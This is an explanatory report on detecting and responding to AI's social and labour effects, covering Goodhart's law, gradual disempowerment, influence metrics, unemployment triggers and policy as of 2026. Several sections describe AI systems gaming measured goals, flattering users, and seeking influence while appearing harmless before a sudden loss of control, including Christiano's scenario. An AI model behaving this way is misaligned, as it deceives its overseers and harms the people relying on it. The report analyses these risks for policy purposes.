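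The index has no scores yet. Kim and colleagues think technology companies are gaining power over the other groups, but they infer this from trends such as cheaper hardware and rising private investment. These trends concern the bases of power, which are fairly easy to count. The degree of power is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe how a vote would have gone without lobbying. An index that relied mainly on countable resources could overstate a rich company's influence, while one that relied mainly on experts would raise the same doubt as the democracy ratings about whether the scores reflect the experts' mood.

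Investment, ownership of computing power and lobbying expenses could still be useful for early warning, because they can be counted and compared with past records, and they may change years before any law does. But the proposed groups are too broad. The civil society group includes the whole public as well as organised pressure groups, so its score might stay the same if workers lost bargaining power while well-funded campaigners gained influence.

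## How indicators can look healthy while people lose ground

Every measure described so far could look healthy during a serious decline, just as an index can stay level while workers lose bargaining power. People or AI systems may learn to improve a figure without improving what it is meant to measure. People may also lose influence long before they lose income, and some harms would come without any earlier decline to measure.

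### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Human empowerment in an AI society* gives the example of standardised tests, which measure real competence but miss many of a student's abilities, so schools and employers overlook talent. It also describes university classrooms where cameras count how many students have their heads up as a sign of attention, though a student can easily learn to look up without listening.

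Suppose a government pays an AI-run employment service for every client who has a job after three months. At first the service places 400 of its 1,000 clients, and 300 of them still have work a year later. It then tries thousands of variations in its advice and keeps whatever raises the three-month figure. Steering people into short seasonal contracts works best. The service now places 600 of 1,000 clients, but only 240 still have work a year later. The official success rate has risen by half, while lasting employment has fallen by a fifth. Past data might not have warned of this, because the two figures could have risen and fallen together until the service began trying to raise only the first.

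A trigger can create the same problem by giving people a reason to influence the indicator. If a government must pay compensation once unemployment in exposed occupations reaches 6%, it can save money by moving people onto training courses, where they may no longer count as unemployed. Deaths are harder to hide in a country that registers nearly all of them, but answers about life satisfaction could improve because a friendly chatbot has persuaded people to expect less.

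Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, extended this problem to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice. It helps much less in working out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can achieve easily measured goals and how well they can achieve others. Police forces, for example, might use it to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but eventually achieve this by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures.

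For a while, people notice such failures and correct the measures. As the systems become more complex, making these corrections also requires AI that is again optimized for something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people are unsure whether things are going well, partly because, as Christiano puts it, "People really will be getting richer for a while." People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, in which case the recognition lag would never end.

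This scenario assumes that researchers fail to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and it rests on reasoning rather than data. People have repaired bad measures and harmful markets many times. *Human empowerment in an AI society* notes, for instance, that societies largely confined new addictive drugs to medicine. Whether such repairs keep working depends on how quickly the problems develop. An agency that takes three years to redesign a survey can cope with a measure that becomes misleading over ten years, but not with one that becomes misleading in a year.

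### Gains that arrive before the costs

A measure can also mislead when nobody is targeting it, if the benefits of a change show up sooner than the costs. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that this happens when firms replace staff with AI. The AI produces convincing output immediately, so managers conclude that they have replaced the skill needed to produce it, and they hire fewer people. Meanwhile, the remaining staff spend more time checking its work, undocumented knowledge disappears, and fewer beginners learn the trade.

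A hypothetical firm has 60 senior and 40 junior programmers. Each year six seniors leave, and the firm promotes six juniors and hires six new ones. It then stops hiring because AI can do the junior work. For more than six years it can still promote juniors to keep 60 seniors, so its output stays steady while its wage bill falls. In the seventh year it runs out of juniors, and after that it loses six seniors a year. A new hire takes nearly seven years to become a senior (40 juniors / 6 promotions a year), so even if the firm resumes hiring as soon as it runs out of juniors, it will lose about 40 of its 60 seniors before the first replacements are ready.

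The firm may never need those replacements if AI can do senior work by then. It would still be vulnerable if the AI failed in a way that nobody still at the firm could diagnose, or if the AI's supplier raised prices.

Rohde draws mainly on evidence from software, where the effects of AI are easiest to observe. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI tools, but believed the tools had sped them up. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. The mistaken belief is still relevant because many estimates of AI's benefits, including those from the British civil service trial, rely on what workers report. Rohde's paper combines other people's findings and doesn't measure how much skill organisations have lost.

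### Losing influence before income

The idea of gradual disempowerment comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which *Human empowerment in an AI society* takes as its starting point. They argue that large social systems serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to keep running, and that AI could weaken this need in three areas:

- The economy: firms need workers, so they have to offer them something. Once AI is cheaper, competition pushes firms to remove people from jobs and then from decisions, such as what to invest in. Firms that hold back lose out to those that don't.
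- Culture: people have always produced the stories, news and ideas that shape what other people want. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended not to last. If AI does the producing, harmful ideas no longer carry that penalty.
- The state: governments depend on citizens for taxes, labour and military service, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and fairly content. A government that can tax AI companies and automate its offices and army has less reason to do so.

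Each loss can speed up the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying, and the resulting laws may favour faster automation. If AI systems also produce much of the media, more voters may see handing decisions to AI as normal progress. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* observes that people are already turning economic interests in AI into political influence for their own reasons, without any AI system seeking power.

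Consumption could stay high while people lose leverage over their government. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from people's work and 20% from companies, and AI then reverses those proportions. The government shares some of the gains through payments that raise every household's income by 30%. Real incomes rise, and poverty and missed mortgage payments fall. But a general strike that once threatened 80% of the government's revenue now threatens 20%, so the government could later cut the payments with much less risk to its revenue.

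Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent, since their governments also depend less on taxing work. Some govern badly, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has shared the money widely. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how strong a country's institutions are when the new revenue arrives.

It also matters whether people can regain lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and there is no realistic way to restore it. A survey of who makes decisions today could help show the loss, but not whether it is permanent.

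### Ownership, votes and AI advisers

The researcher Tom Davidson raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and Kulveit and others reply in the comments. Davidson's economic objection is that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI systems can invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest.

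Kulveit replies that property and taxation depend on a state to enforce them, so people would rely on it more than they do now. Another commenter adds that someone who loses her savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. Owning something in name also doesn't guarantee control over it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, which collects money for "His Majesty" although the king has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

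Davidson accepts that a small fraction of people would own most of the capital, and expects power to concentrate among them rather than pass out of human control. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is much less reassuring about welfare, because most people would lose influence either way.

People would also keep their votes, and leaders would keep their legal authority. Davidson doubts that the few people running the leading states and AI companies would let competition take away their control when they could agree to stop competing. Kulveit answers that formal power can become empty, as the British monarch's did, and that a government's AI systems would probably serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. But a commenter points out that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and rebels overthrew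 James II. If people usually fight to keep power, some of the struggle should be visible before they lose it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticises gradual scenarios for including plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but almost none, such as protests or new political movements, that slows the decline. Fear of advanced AI could also cause a political upheaval before the AI exists, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. These reactions make a smooth, unopposed decline seem unlikely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Christiano also expects popular pressure for reform, but thinks it would mostly be poorly directed.

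Davidson also hopes that truthful AI advisers would warn people about what they were losing and act in their interests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how chatbots advise people. The study used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

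But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such feedback in training, so the market may reward advisers that flatter people or decide for them. Some users who sent personal messages that the AI had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Davidson also argues that if disempowerment is gradual, people will have time to study it and respond, with help from better AI. That is true only if some indicator reveals it while they can still act, and gradual disempowerment would reduce their ability to respond.

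### Harm without an earlier decline

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, the harm comes suddenly. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, and at first they could best gain it by being useful and appearing harmless. They might help firms make money and give good advice. People would fix small failures as they happened, but Christiano warns that if they are good at this, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would prompt a serious response. The catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

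Welfare statistics would give no warning of a sudden loss of control over AI, because people's lives would be as good as before, or better, until it happened. Suppose the estimated chance of such a loss in the next few years is 5%, and healthy welfare figures are 90% likely whether or not one is coming. Seeing healthy figures then leaves the estimate at 5%. If useful AI made healthy figures more likely before a loss of control (90%, compared with 80% otherwise), seeing them would raise the estimate to 5.6%.

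Any warning would have to come from the AI systems themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a list of seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, and changes in a model's behaviour over time. AI companies and outside testers can look for these, but statistical agencies can't find them through household surveys.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different path to catastrophe, which Jedlička summarises. In her account, many lesser harms from AI, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, accumulate and weaken society until some event makes it collapse. If the yearly chance of collapse started at 0.1% and each of these five harms doubled it, any one alone would raise it to only 0.2%, but all five would raise it to 3.2%. Agencies that each monitored one harm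 could all correctly report that theirs was a small problem.

Social and economic indicators would be more useful on this path, because people would suffer some of the harms before the collapse. Jedlička's criticism applies here too, since people would probably try to limit the harms along the way. The two accounts can also both be right, because a society already weakened by accumulated harms would be less able to recover from the failures Christiano describes.

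### Attempts to measure influence

Measures of income and health can't show a loss of influence, so some researchers want to measure it directly. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard meant to collect indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and social systems. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux, of the research organisation RAND, propose a more exact approach based on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. They track how many people the smallest such groups need, who belongs to them, and how they are distributed.

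For example, a committee of five people that decides by majority has ten groups of three that can settle a vote. If AI systems take two of the seats, the smallest winning group still has three members, but only one of the ten groups is made up only of people. If the two systems are copies of the same model and always agree, they need only one of the three people to vote with them for a majority.

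People can lose influence even if they keep all five seats on the committee. An AI system might choose which three of 100 proposals the committee sees. Moon and Boudreaux include this kind of agenda control in their model, but it would be hard to observe in a real ministry, where nobody records the proposals that the committee never sees. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in important decisions, and regular checks on whether organisations could return decisions to people.

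*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formula for one person taking advice from an AI system:

D = V(alone) − E[V(with AI)]

Here V(alone) is how well she could have achieved her original goals without the AI, and E[V(with AI)] is how well she can expect to achieve them with it. If she would have scored 60 alone and scores 80 with the AI, D is −20 and the AI has empowered her. If she later depends on bad advice and scores 50, D is +10. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without AI, but a randomised trial could estimate the average difference for a group. The model leaves out cases where the AI changes what people want.

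Sharma and colleagues measured real use, and their measurements could be repeated regularly. In their feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, though a change in which users gave feedback could explain it. Their method examines one conversation at a time, so it can't track what happens to a person over years or who controls a country's institutions.

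*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control in the armed forces might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. The research priorities it takes from Kulveit and colleagues include distinguishing AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't make this distinction. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have lost control of their software, or they may be able to build far more of what they want.

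### Two readings of AI-written code

Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at two companies, roughly the share Anthropic reported for its coding tool, Claude Code. An adoption survey would give both the same score, but other evidence could distinguish between them. Most of the tests below follow suggestions in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*.

| Test | Programmers in control | Programmers losing control |
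|---|---|---|
| Plant faults in code awaiting approval | They catch most of them | They approve most of them |
| Ask what a change will do before running it | They usually predict it correctly | The result often surprises them |
| Have them repair a failure without AI | They are slower but succeed | They can't find the cause |
| Interview them about how they choose what to build | They set the aims and reject many suggestions | They mostly accept what the AI proposes |

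If one company's reviewers caught 32 of 40 planted faults and another's caught 12 of 40, the 50-percentage-point difference would be about five standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. Detecting a gradual decline is harder. If a team starts by catching 80% of faults, its rate must fall by about 28 points before two rounds of 40 faults have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 160 faults in each round, a fall of about 14 points would be enough.

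The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. A commenter on the proposal notes that such tests tend to cover failures people already expect, and miss cases where staff spot a problem but managers respond slowly or ignore it for fear of legal liability. A poor result on one test may not matter if people no longer need the skill it measures. Sharma and colleagues compare some lost skills to navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have GPS. Forgetting the details of a computer language may be a small loss for a programmer, compared with the important loss of no longer being able to tell whether software does what its users need.

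The company and its programmers could also fare differently. A company that passes all four tests with a third of its former staff has more control over its software than before. The remaining programmers may enjoy the work more, but they are easier to replace if AI can do most of it. Those who left have no say in the software, and a study that interviewed only current employees would miss them.

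## Turning a warning into action

Governments have ignored good warnings about harms far easier to measure than a loss of influence. In August 2010 FEWS NET, a famine warning network funded by the US government, forecast poor rains in the Horn of Africa because unusually cool water in the Pacific tends to dry out the region. The rains of October to December failed. By March 2011 analysts were warning that southern Somalia could face famine if the next rains also failed. Those rains came late and were poor. Donors gave little extra money until the United Nations declared a famine in two regions on 20 July, after which aid rose quickly.

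The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, more than half of them children under five. Roughly half of the deaths came before the declaration.

The declaration was bound to come late because of how agencies define famine. At least a fifth of households must face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and more than two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day. Donors who wait for a declaration respond only after people are already dying at that rate, which in a region of a million people means over 200 deaths a day, or about 6,000 a month.

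The delay had other causes too. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of the area and had barred many aid agencies, and US counter-terrorism law could punish agencies whose food ended up with the group. These obstacles were serious, but most remained in July, when the money came. Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House later put much of the blame on political incentives. Officials who spent $100 million on food before a season of good rains would have to explain the waste, but they were seldom blamed for waiting for certainty. The people at risk also had no vote in the donor countries.

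The American response to the pandemic was far quicker. New unemployment claims rose from about 282,000 in the week ending 14 March 2020 to about 3.3 million the following week. The previous record was 695,000, in 1982. The 3.3 million figure came out on 26 March, and President Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion the next day. It added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people, who normally can't claim them.

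The Senate had already passed the law by 96 votes to 0 late on 25 March, hours before the record figure appeared. Senators didn't need the statistic because governments had ordered shops and restaurants to close, everyone knew why, and nobody could blame the waiters and shop assistants for losing their jobs.

### What made the difference

| | Somalia, 2010–11 | US, March 2020 | US graduate hiring since 2022 |
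|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Worsened over about a year | Claims rose nearly twelvefold in a week | Worsens by a fraction of a point a month |
| Visibility | Mostly aid workers and analysts at first | Almost everyone | Graduates, their families and people who study payroll records |
| Cause | Drought, war and high food prices | The pandemic | Disputed |
| Political cost of waiting | Low for donors | High, in an election year | Low so far |

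On all four points, the decline in graduate hiring looks more like the Somali case than the American one. A sudden wave of AI layoffs would be more like March 2020, though people would argue longer about the cause.

In both past cases, most of the money came in response to harm that had already begun. Governments can act earlier. When drought returned to Somalia in late 2016, donors remembered 2011 and gave a lot of money in the first months of 2017. The UN never declared a famine. A later estimate still put the extra deaths in 2017 and 2018 at about 45,000, far fewer than in the earlier crisis. Early money was only part of the reason, because aid agencies also had better access and payments by mobile phone had spread.

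Agencies have since tried to rely less on memory by agreeing in advance on the forecast that will trigger action, the plan and the money. In July 2020 a forecast of severe flooding in Bangladesh triggered cash payments to more than 20,000 poor households, most of which received the money before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared them with similar households that had missed out, largely for administrative reasons, and found that those that got the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Floods suit this method because forecasters have decades of river records and everyone agrees on what counts as high water, but nobody has such records for an AI transformation.

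### The Sahm rule

The best-known trigger for responding to economic harm comes from Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist. In 2019 she proposed that the government automatically send money to households when a recession begins, with a simple rule for identifying when that happens. The rule takes the average unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest such average from the previous 12 months. A result of 0.5 percentage points or more signals a recession. The rule is a coincident indicator, and its signal usually comes a few months after a recession starts.

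In 2024, for example, unemployment was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. That was 0.53 percentage points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6%, enough to trigger the rule.

The Sahm rule came close to triggering again in November 2025. The government shutdown had left October without an unemployment rate, so Econbrowser's *A Conjectured Sahm Index for November [corrected]* used 4.5%, halfway between September and November. The resulting average was 4.5%, which was 0.43 points above the low of 4.07%. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that one more month at 4.6% would trigger the rule, but unemployment fell instead. FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator (SAHMREALTIME)* shows 0.27 for February 2026 and 0.07 for June.

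The rule gave no signal in November 2026 either. Unemployment was 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November. Even if the lowest average of the previous year had been 4.0%, September's rate would have had to be 5.4% to bring the latest average up to the 4.5% needed for a signal, and it was far lower.

According to atpercent, an anonymous blog, the 2024 signal was the first since 1970 that wasn't soon followed by a recession. The blog attributes the false alarm to immigration, an explanation Sahm also considered plausible. Suppose a workforce of 1,000 people has 36 unemployed, a rate of 3.6%. If six immigrants arrive and start looking for work, the rate rises to about 4.2%, enough to eventually trigger the rule even though nobody has lost a job.

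Fortune gives part of the credit for avoiding a recession to the Federal Reserve, which began cutting interest rates that September. If the cuts did prevent a recession, the warning was less wrong than it looks. Similarly, a government that responded early and well to a warning about AI might be accused of panicking over nothing.

### Declines the rule would miss

The unemployment rate fell in November 2026 because people left the workforce, which Rainey reports had shrunk by a million in a year. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts unemployment at 6.9 million people. If another million people had stayed in the workforce and looked for jobs without finding any, the rate would have been about 4.6%. This is an extreme case, since many people who leave are retiring, but it shows that falling participation can hide a rise in joblessness as large as the one Sahm's rule is meant to detect.

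The rule would miss a slow decline. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points every year, the latest average would never be more than 0.4 points above the low of the past 12 months, so the rate could go from 4% to 8% in ten years without a signal. A second test against a fixed year, such as 2019, would catch such a rise, though changes in the age of the workforce would gradually make the comparison less fair.

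Young people who never get a first job may also be missing from the unemployment rate. A popular alternative, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, leaves out everyone under 25, which is a problem when tracking the effects of AI. A trigger for graduates would need its own data series, with a sample large enough to keep chance from setting it off.

### Tying benefits and AI rules to triggers

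American unemployment insurance already has a trigger. Under the Extended Benefits programme of 1970, a state must pay for additional weeks of benefits if at least 5% of insured workers are claiming and that rate is at least 120% of its average in the same season of the previous two years. States can also adopt a looser test based on total unemployment. The comparison with earlier years is a serious weakness if jobs disappear for good. If the claims rate rises from 3% to 6% and stays there for years, the extra weeks start at once but stop when the two-year average catches up, although just as many people are out of work. In 2010 Congress therefore had to let states look back three years instead of two.

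Anthropic (2026) says in its economic policy framework that these triggers can work late and unevenly, and suggests making them automatic and uniform across states. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, likewise wants a national system that expands when layoffs spike. Anthropic goes further and ties a whole set of policies to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, the government would prepare, for example by giving every American an investment account. These accounts need years to grow, so they have to start before any trouble is visible.
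- At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and retraining, and support new entrants who can't find a first job. Anthropic would also support rules that limit how fast firms replace people, provided they apply to all firms.
- Above historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and lasting income support, such as a basic income.

A rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about ten million more Americans out of work, so limits on AI would come very late under this framework. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in when such limits begin, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the number, though it doesn't make 10% wrong. The framework also recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but sets no levels for them.

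Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a single index that regulators could use to limit automation before unemployment rises. The index multiplies three scores, each close to 1 in an economy with no further automation:

- Agency: how many people have work, whether it pays enough to live on, and whether the hours that automation frees are of use to them.
- Wellbeing: how much time people have for family and rest.
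- Economic stability: output per person, adjusted for inequality and employment.

A country would try to keep the index above 1 by limiting how many weekly working hours it automates and making sure that a minimum share of the freed hours benefits workers. The index multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and stability. This is meant to stop a good score from making up for a bad one, but it does so only when a score is near zero. With agency at 0.8, wellbeing at 1.6 and stability at 0.9, the index is 1.15, although two of the three scores have fallen.

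### Gaming, thresholds and disputed causes

Kandasamy's own simulation shows how someone could game the index. Software agents whose only goal was a higher score found a solution with a lot of automation and little redistribution, because wellbeing was high enough to keep the overall score up. Kandasamy concludes that a government would have to enforce the minimum share separately.

The right level for that minimum is very uncertain. With US-style inputs from the paper's main example, its formula gives 24% of the freed hours. In the simulation, where the agents settled on some of the inputs, the minimum is about 42%. The formula uses only the economic part of the index, and using all three parts, with the freed hours split evenly between family and rest, gives about 20%. A country at 30% would meet two of these minimums but not the third. Inequality figures also come out slowly, so even a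 well-designed index of this kind would be late.

A trigger that requires proof of AI's role has a different problem, because the proof can be so hard to provide that nobody gets help. In 1962 Congress offered help to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but only if they could show that tariff cuts were the main reason. The government didn't approve a single group of workers in the first seven years, and Congress loosened the test in 1974.

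Since 2025, New York has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI is a reason. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer said yes in the first year, so a benefit that depended on this disclosure would have paid nobody in that time. Yet companies across the US blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The two counts cover different places and kinds of layoff, so they needn't match. But employers who blame AI in public may avoid doing so on a government form, especially if a tax or a fine could follow.

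### What exists in December 2026

California has done more than most. On 21 May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI and jobs. Its requests to state agencies include a report on early warning signs, a review of severance pay and ideas for giving people a share in AI's profits (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, 2026). In the Daily Journal, Elena Baca, a lawyer who advises employers, described the order as an instruction to agencies to study the matter and report back.

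The order gave the labour agency 180 days, until 17 November, to recommend policies. The most concrete result by then was the monthly tracker of unemployment claims by AI exposure. The Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026) presented it in June as an early warning system. The tracker is meant to show where people may need retraining or help with job searches, but the state is not obliged to provide either, however high claims rise.

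The legislature also passed SB 951, a disclosure law. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced it on 30 September along with other worker protections. From July 2027, employers must say when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish a quarterly summary. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a note by the law firm Littler, points out that the notice period stays at 60 days and the penalties don't change. The law also requires a study of AI's effect on hiring, which layoff notices don't cover.

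| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California claims tracker | Running since June 2026 | Monthly figures |
| California SB 951 | Takes effect July 2027 | Employers disclose, the state publishes |
| New York layoff notices | Running since 2025 | Employers disclose |
| Connecticut AI law | In effect since October 2026 | Employers disclose |
| US AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill in Congress | Employers would report AI layoffs |
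| EU expert group | Planned | Scenarios and monitoring tools |
| US Extended Benefits | In force since 1970 | Extra weeks of benefits above a trigger |

Only the last of these commits a government to pay anyone, and it is unrelated to AI. Measurement is easier to agree on than spending because it is cheap and offends few people. Measurement is still necessary, since no trigger can work without good figures.

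The federal bill has bipartisan sponsors in the Senate, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. The federal government has also planned an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Department of Labor. The hub hadn't opened when *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organisation GovAI, suggested what it should study. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends going beyond monitoring by preparing rapid responses and designing a programme for displaced workers that could expand if more people need it.

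In Europe, the European Commission has promised a group of experts to develop scenarios and tools for early warning. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, want a permanent body as well, modelled on Britain's AI Economics Institute. It would sit in the Commission's employment department and publish live dashboards rather than occasional reports. They describe a workshop in Brussels in June 2026 where economists, officials and campaigners chose four indicators to watch first:

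- Vacancies for junior jobs.
- AI exposure and adoption in each occupation.
- Changes in how firms are organised that are due to AI.
- The labour share of GDP.

Junior vacancies would probably give the earliest sign of harm, and the labour share would show whether workers as a group were receiving a smaller share of national income. The third indicator is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide which changes are due to AI. None of the four covers health, life satisfaction or public services. Participants also noted that the companies that sell AI hold the good data on its use, so Goodger and Wierzbicka want researchers to have a legal right to see those data. Whichever indicators a dashboard shows, someone needs the power and money to respond to it.

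### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing course is slow and expensive. A city in 1910 could have kept its tram lines and limited parking at little cost. By 1960, its people had bought houses they could reach only by car.

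AI could make the second half of the dilemma worse. Unlike the car, which left drivers just as able to vote, strike or protest, AI might weaken people's influence over governments and employers, as the idea of gradual disempowerment suggests. If so, the later a warning comes, the less power people will have to insist on a response. This is an argument for writing triggers into law now, while governments still depend heavily on people's work and taxes. Kandasamy makes the related claim that the time for action ends years before ordinary statistics show a crisis. The claim rests on economic theory and projections that use an illustrative threshold, so it is a reason for concern rather than a finding.

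Few pensioners work or could strike, yet they defend their pensions very successfully because they vote in large numbers and most people expect to grow old. People who lost their jobs to AI might do the same. But today's pensioners live in a state that still needs workers, so their success doesn't show what would happen in one that needs hardly any. Passing a law early wouldn't guarantee protection either, since a later government could repeal it.

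Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and keeping options open. A rule that expires after a year unless lawmakers renew it follows this advice. So does limiting AI in a few occupations, which would let lawmakers see the effects before applying such limits to the whole economy.

### Helping people whatever the cause

Some policies would be worth having even if AI caused few job losses. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the unions, argues that panic about AI distracts from employers' excessive power, and that the best AI policy is better social insurance, stronger unions and low unemployment. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* also argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Such help, like Friedman's automatic payments, doesn't require knowing whether AI caused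 the job losses.

Repairing the benefit system is an obvious place to start. Anthropic notes that many states still run unemployment insurance on old systems that were overwhelmed by claims in 2020, took months to carry out emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars by mistake. Although Congress acted within two weeks, some of the help reached people much later. Faster systems would shorten that delay in any downturn.

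This approach has limits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that unemployment insurance was never designed for large, lasting shifts in the labour market, and that sweeping job losses would require something else. The right response would then depend on why jobs were being lost. Paying firms to keep their staff makes sense if demand for their work will recover, but otherwise it keeps people in jobs with no future. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse, by tying income more closely to employment just when society needs to loosen that tie.

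How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what a mistake would cost. If C is the cost of responding to a false alarm and B is the net benefit of responding to a real one, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability p of a real decline satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

The amounts in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Net benefit if it is real | Probability needed |
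|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the benefit system | $0.1 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| Extend unemployment benefits | $1 billion | $2 billion | 33% |
| Slow the use of AI across the economy | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |

An alarm that raised the probability of a decline to 49%, as in the earlier example of local labour markets, would justify the first two responses but not quite the third. Policies that help whatever the cause have a low C, because even if the alarm is false, the money still goes to people who are out of work. Sending cheques to every household, as Sahm proposed for recessions, would be more expensive if the alarm were false. With unemployment low and prices already rising faster than wages, much of that money could just push prices up.

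The downsides of slowing AI are the hardest to estimate. Slowing it in response to a false alarm could delay better medicines and cheaper services for millions of people, and a country that slowed down alone might lose business to others without protecting many jobs. If the alarm is real and the losses would be permanent, B could be far larger than any figure in the table, and a much lower probability would be enough to justify acting. A limit that expired after 90 days would also require less certainty than a permanent one, because a mistake would do less harm.
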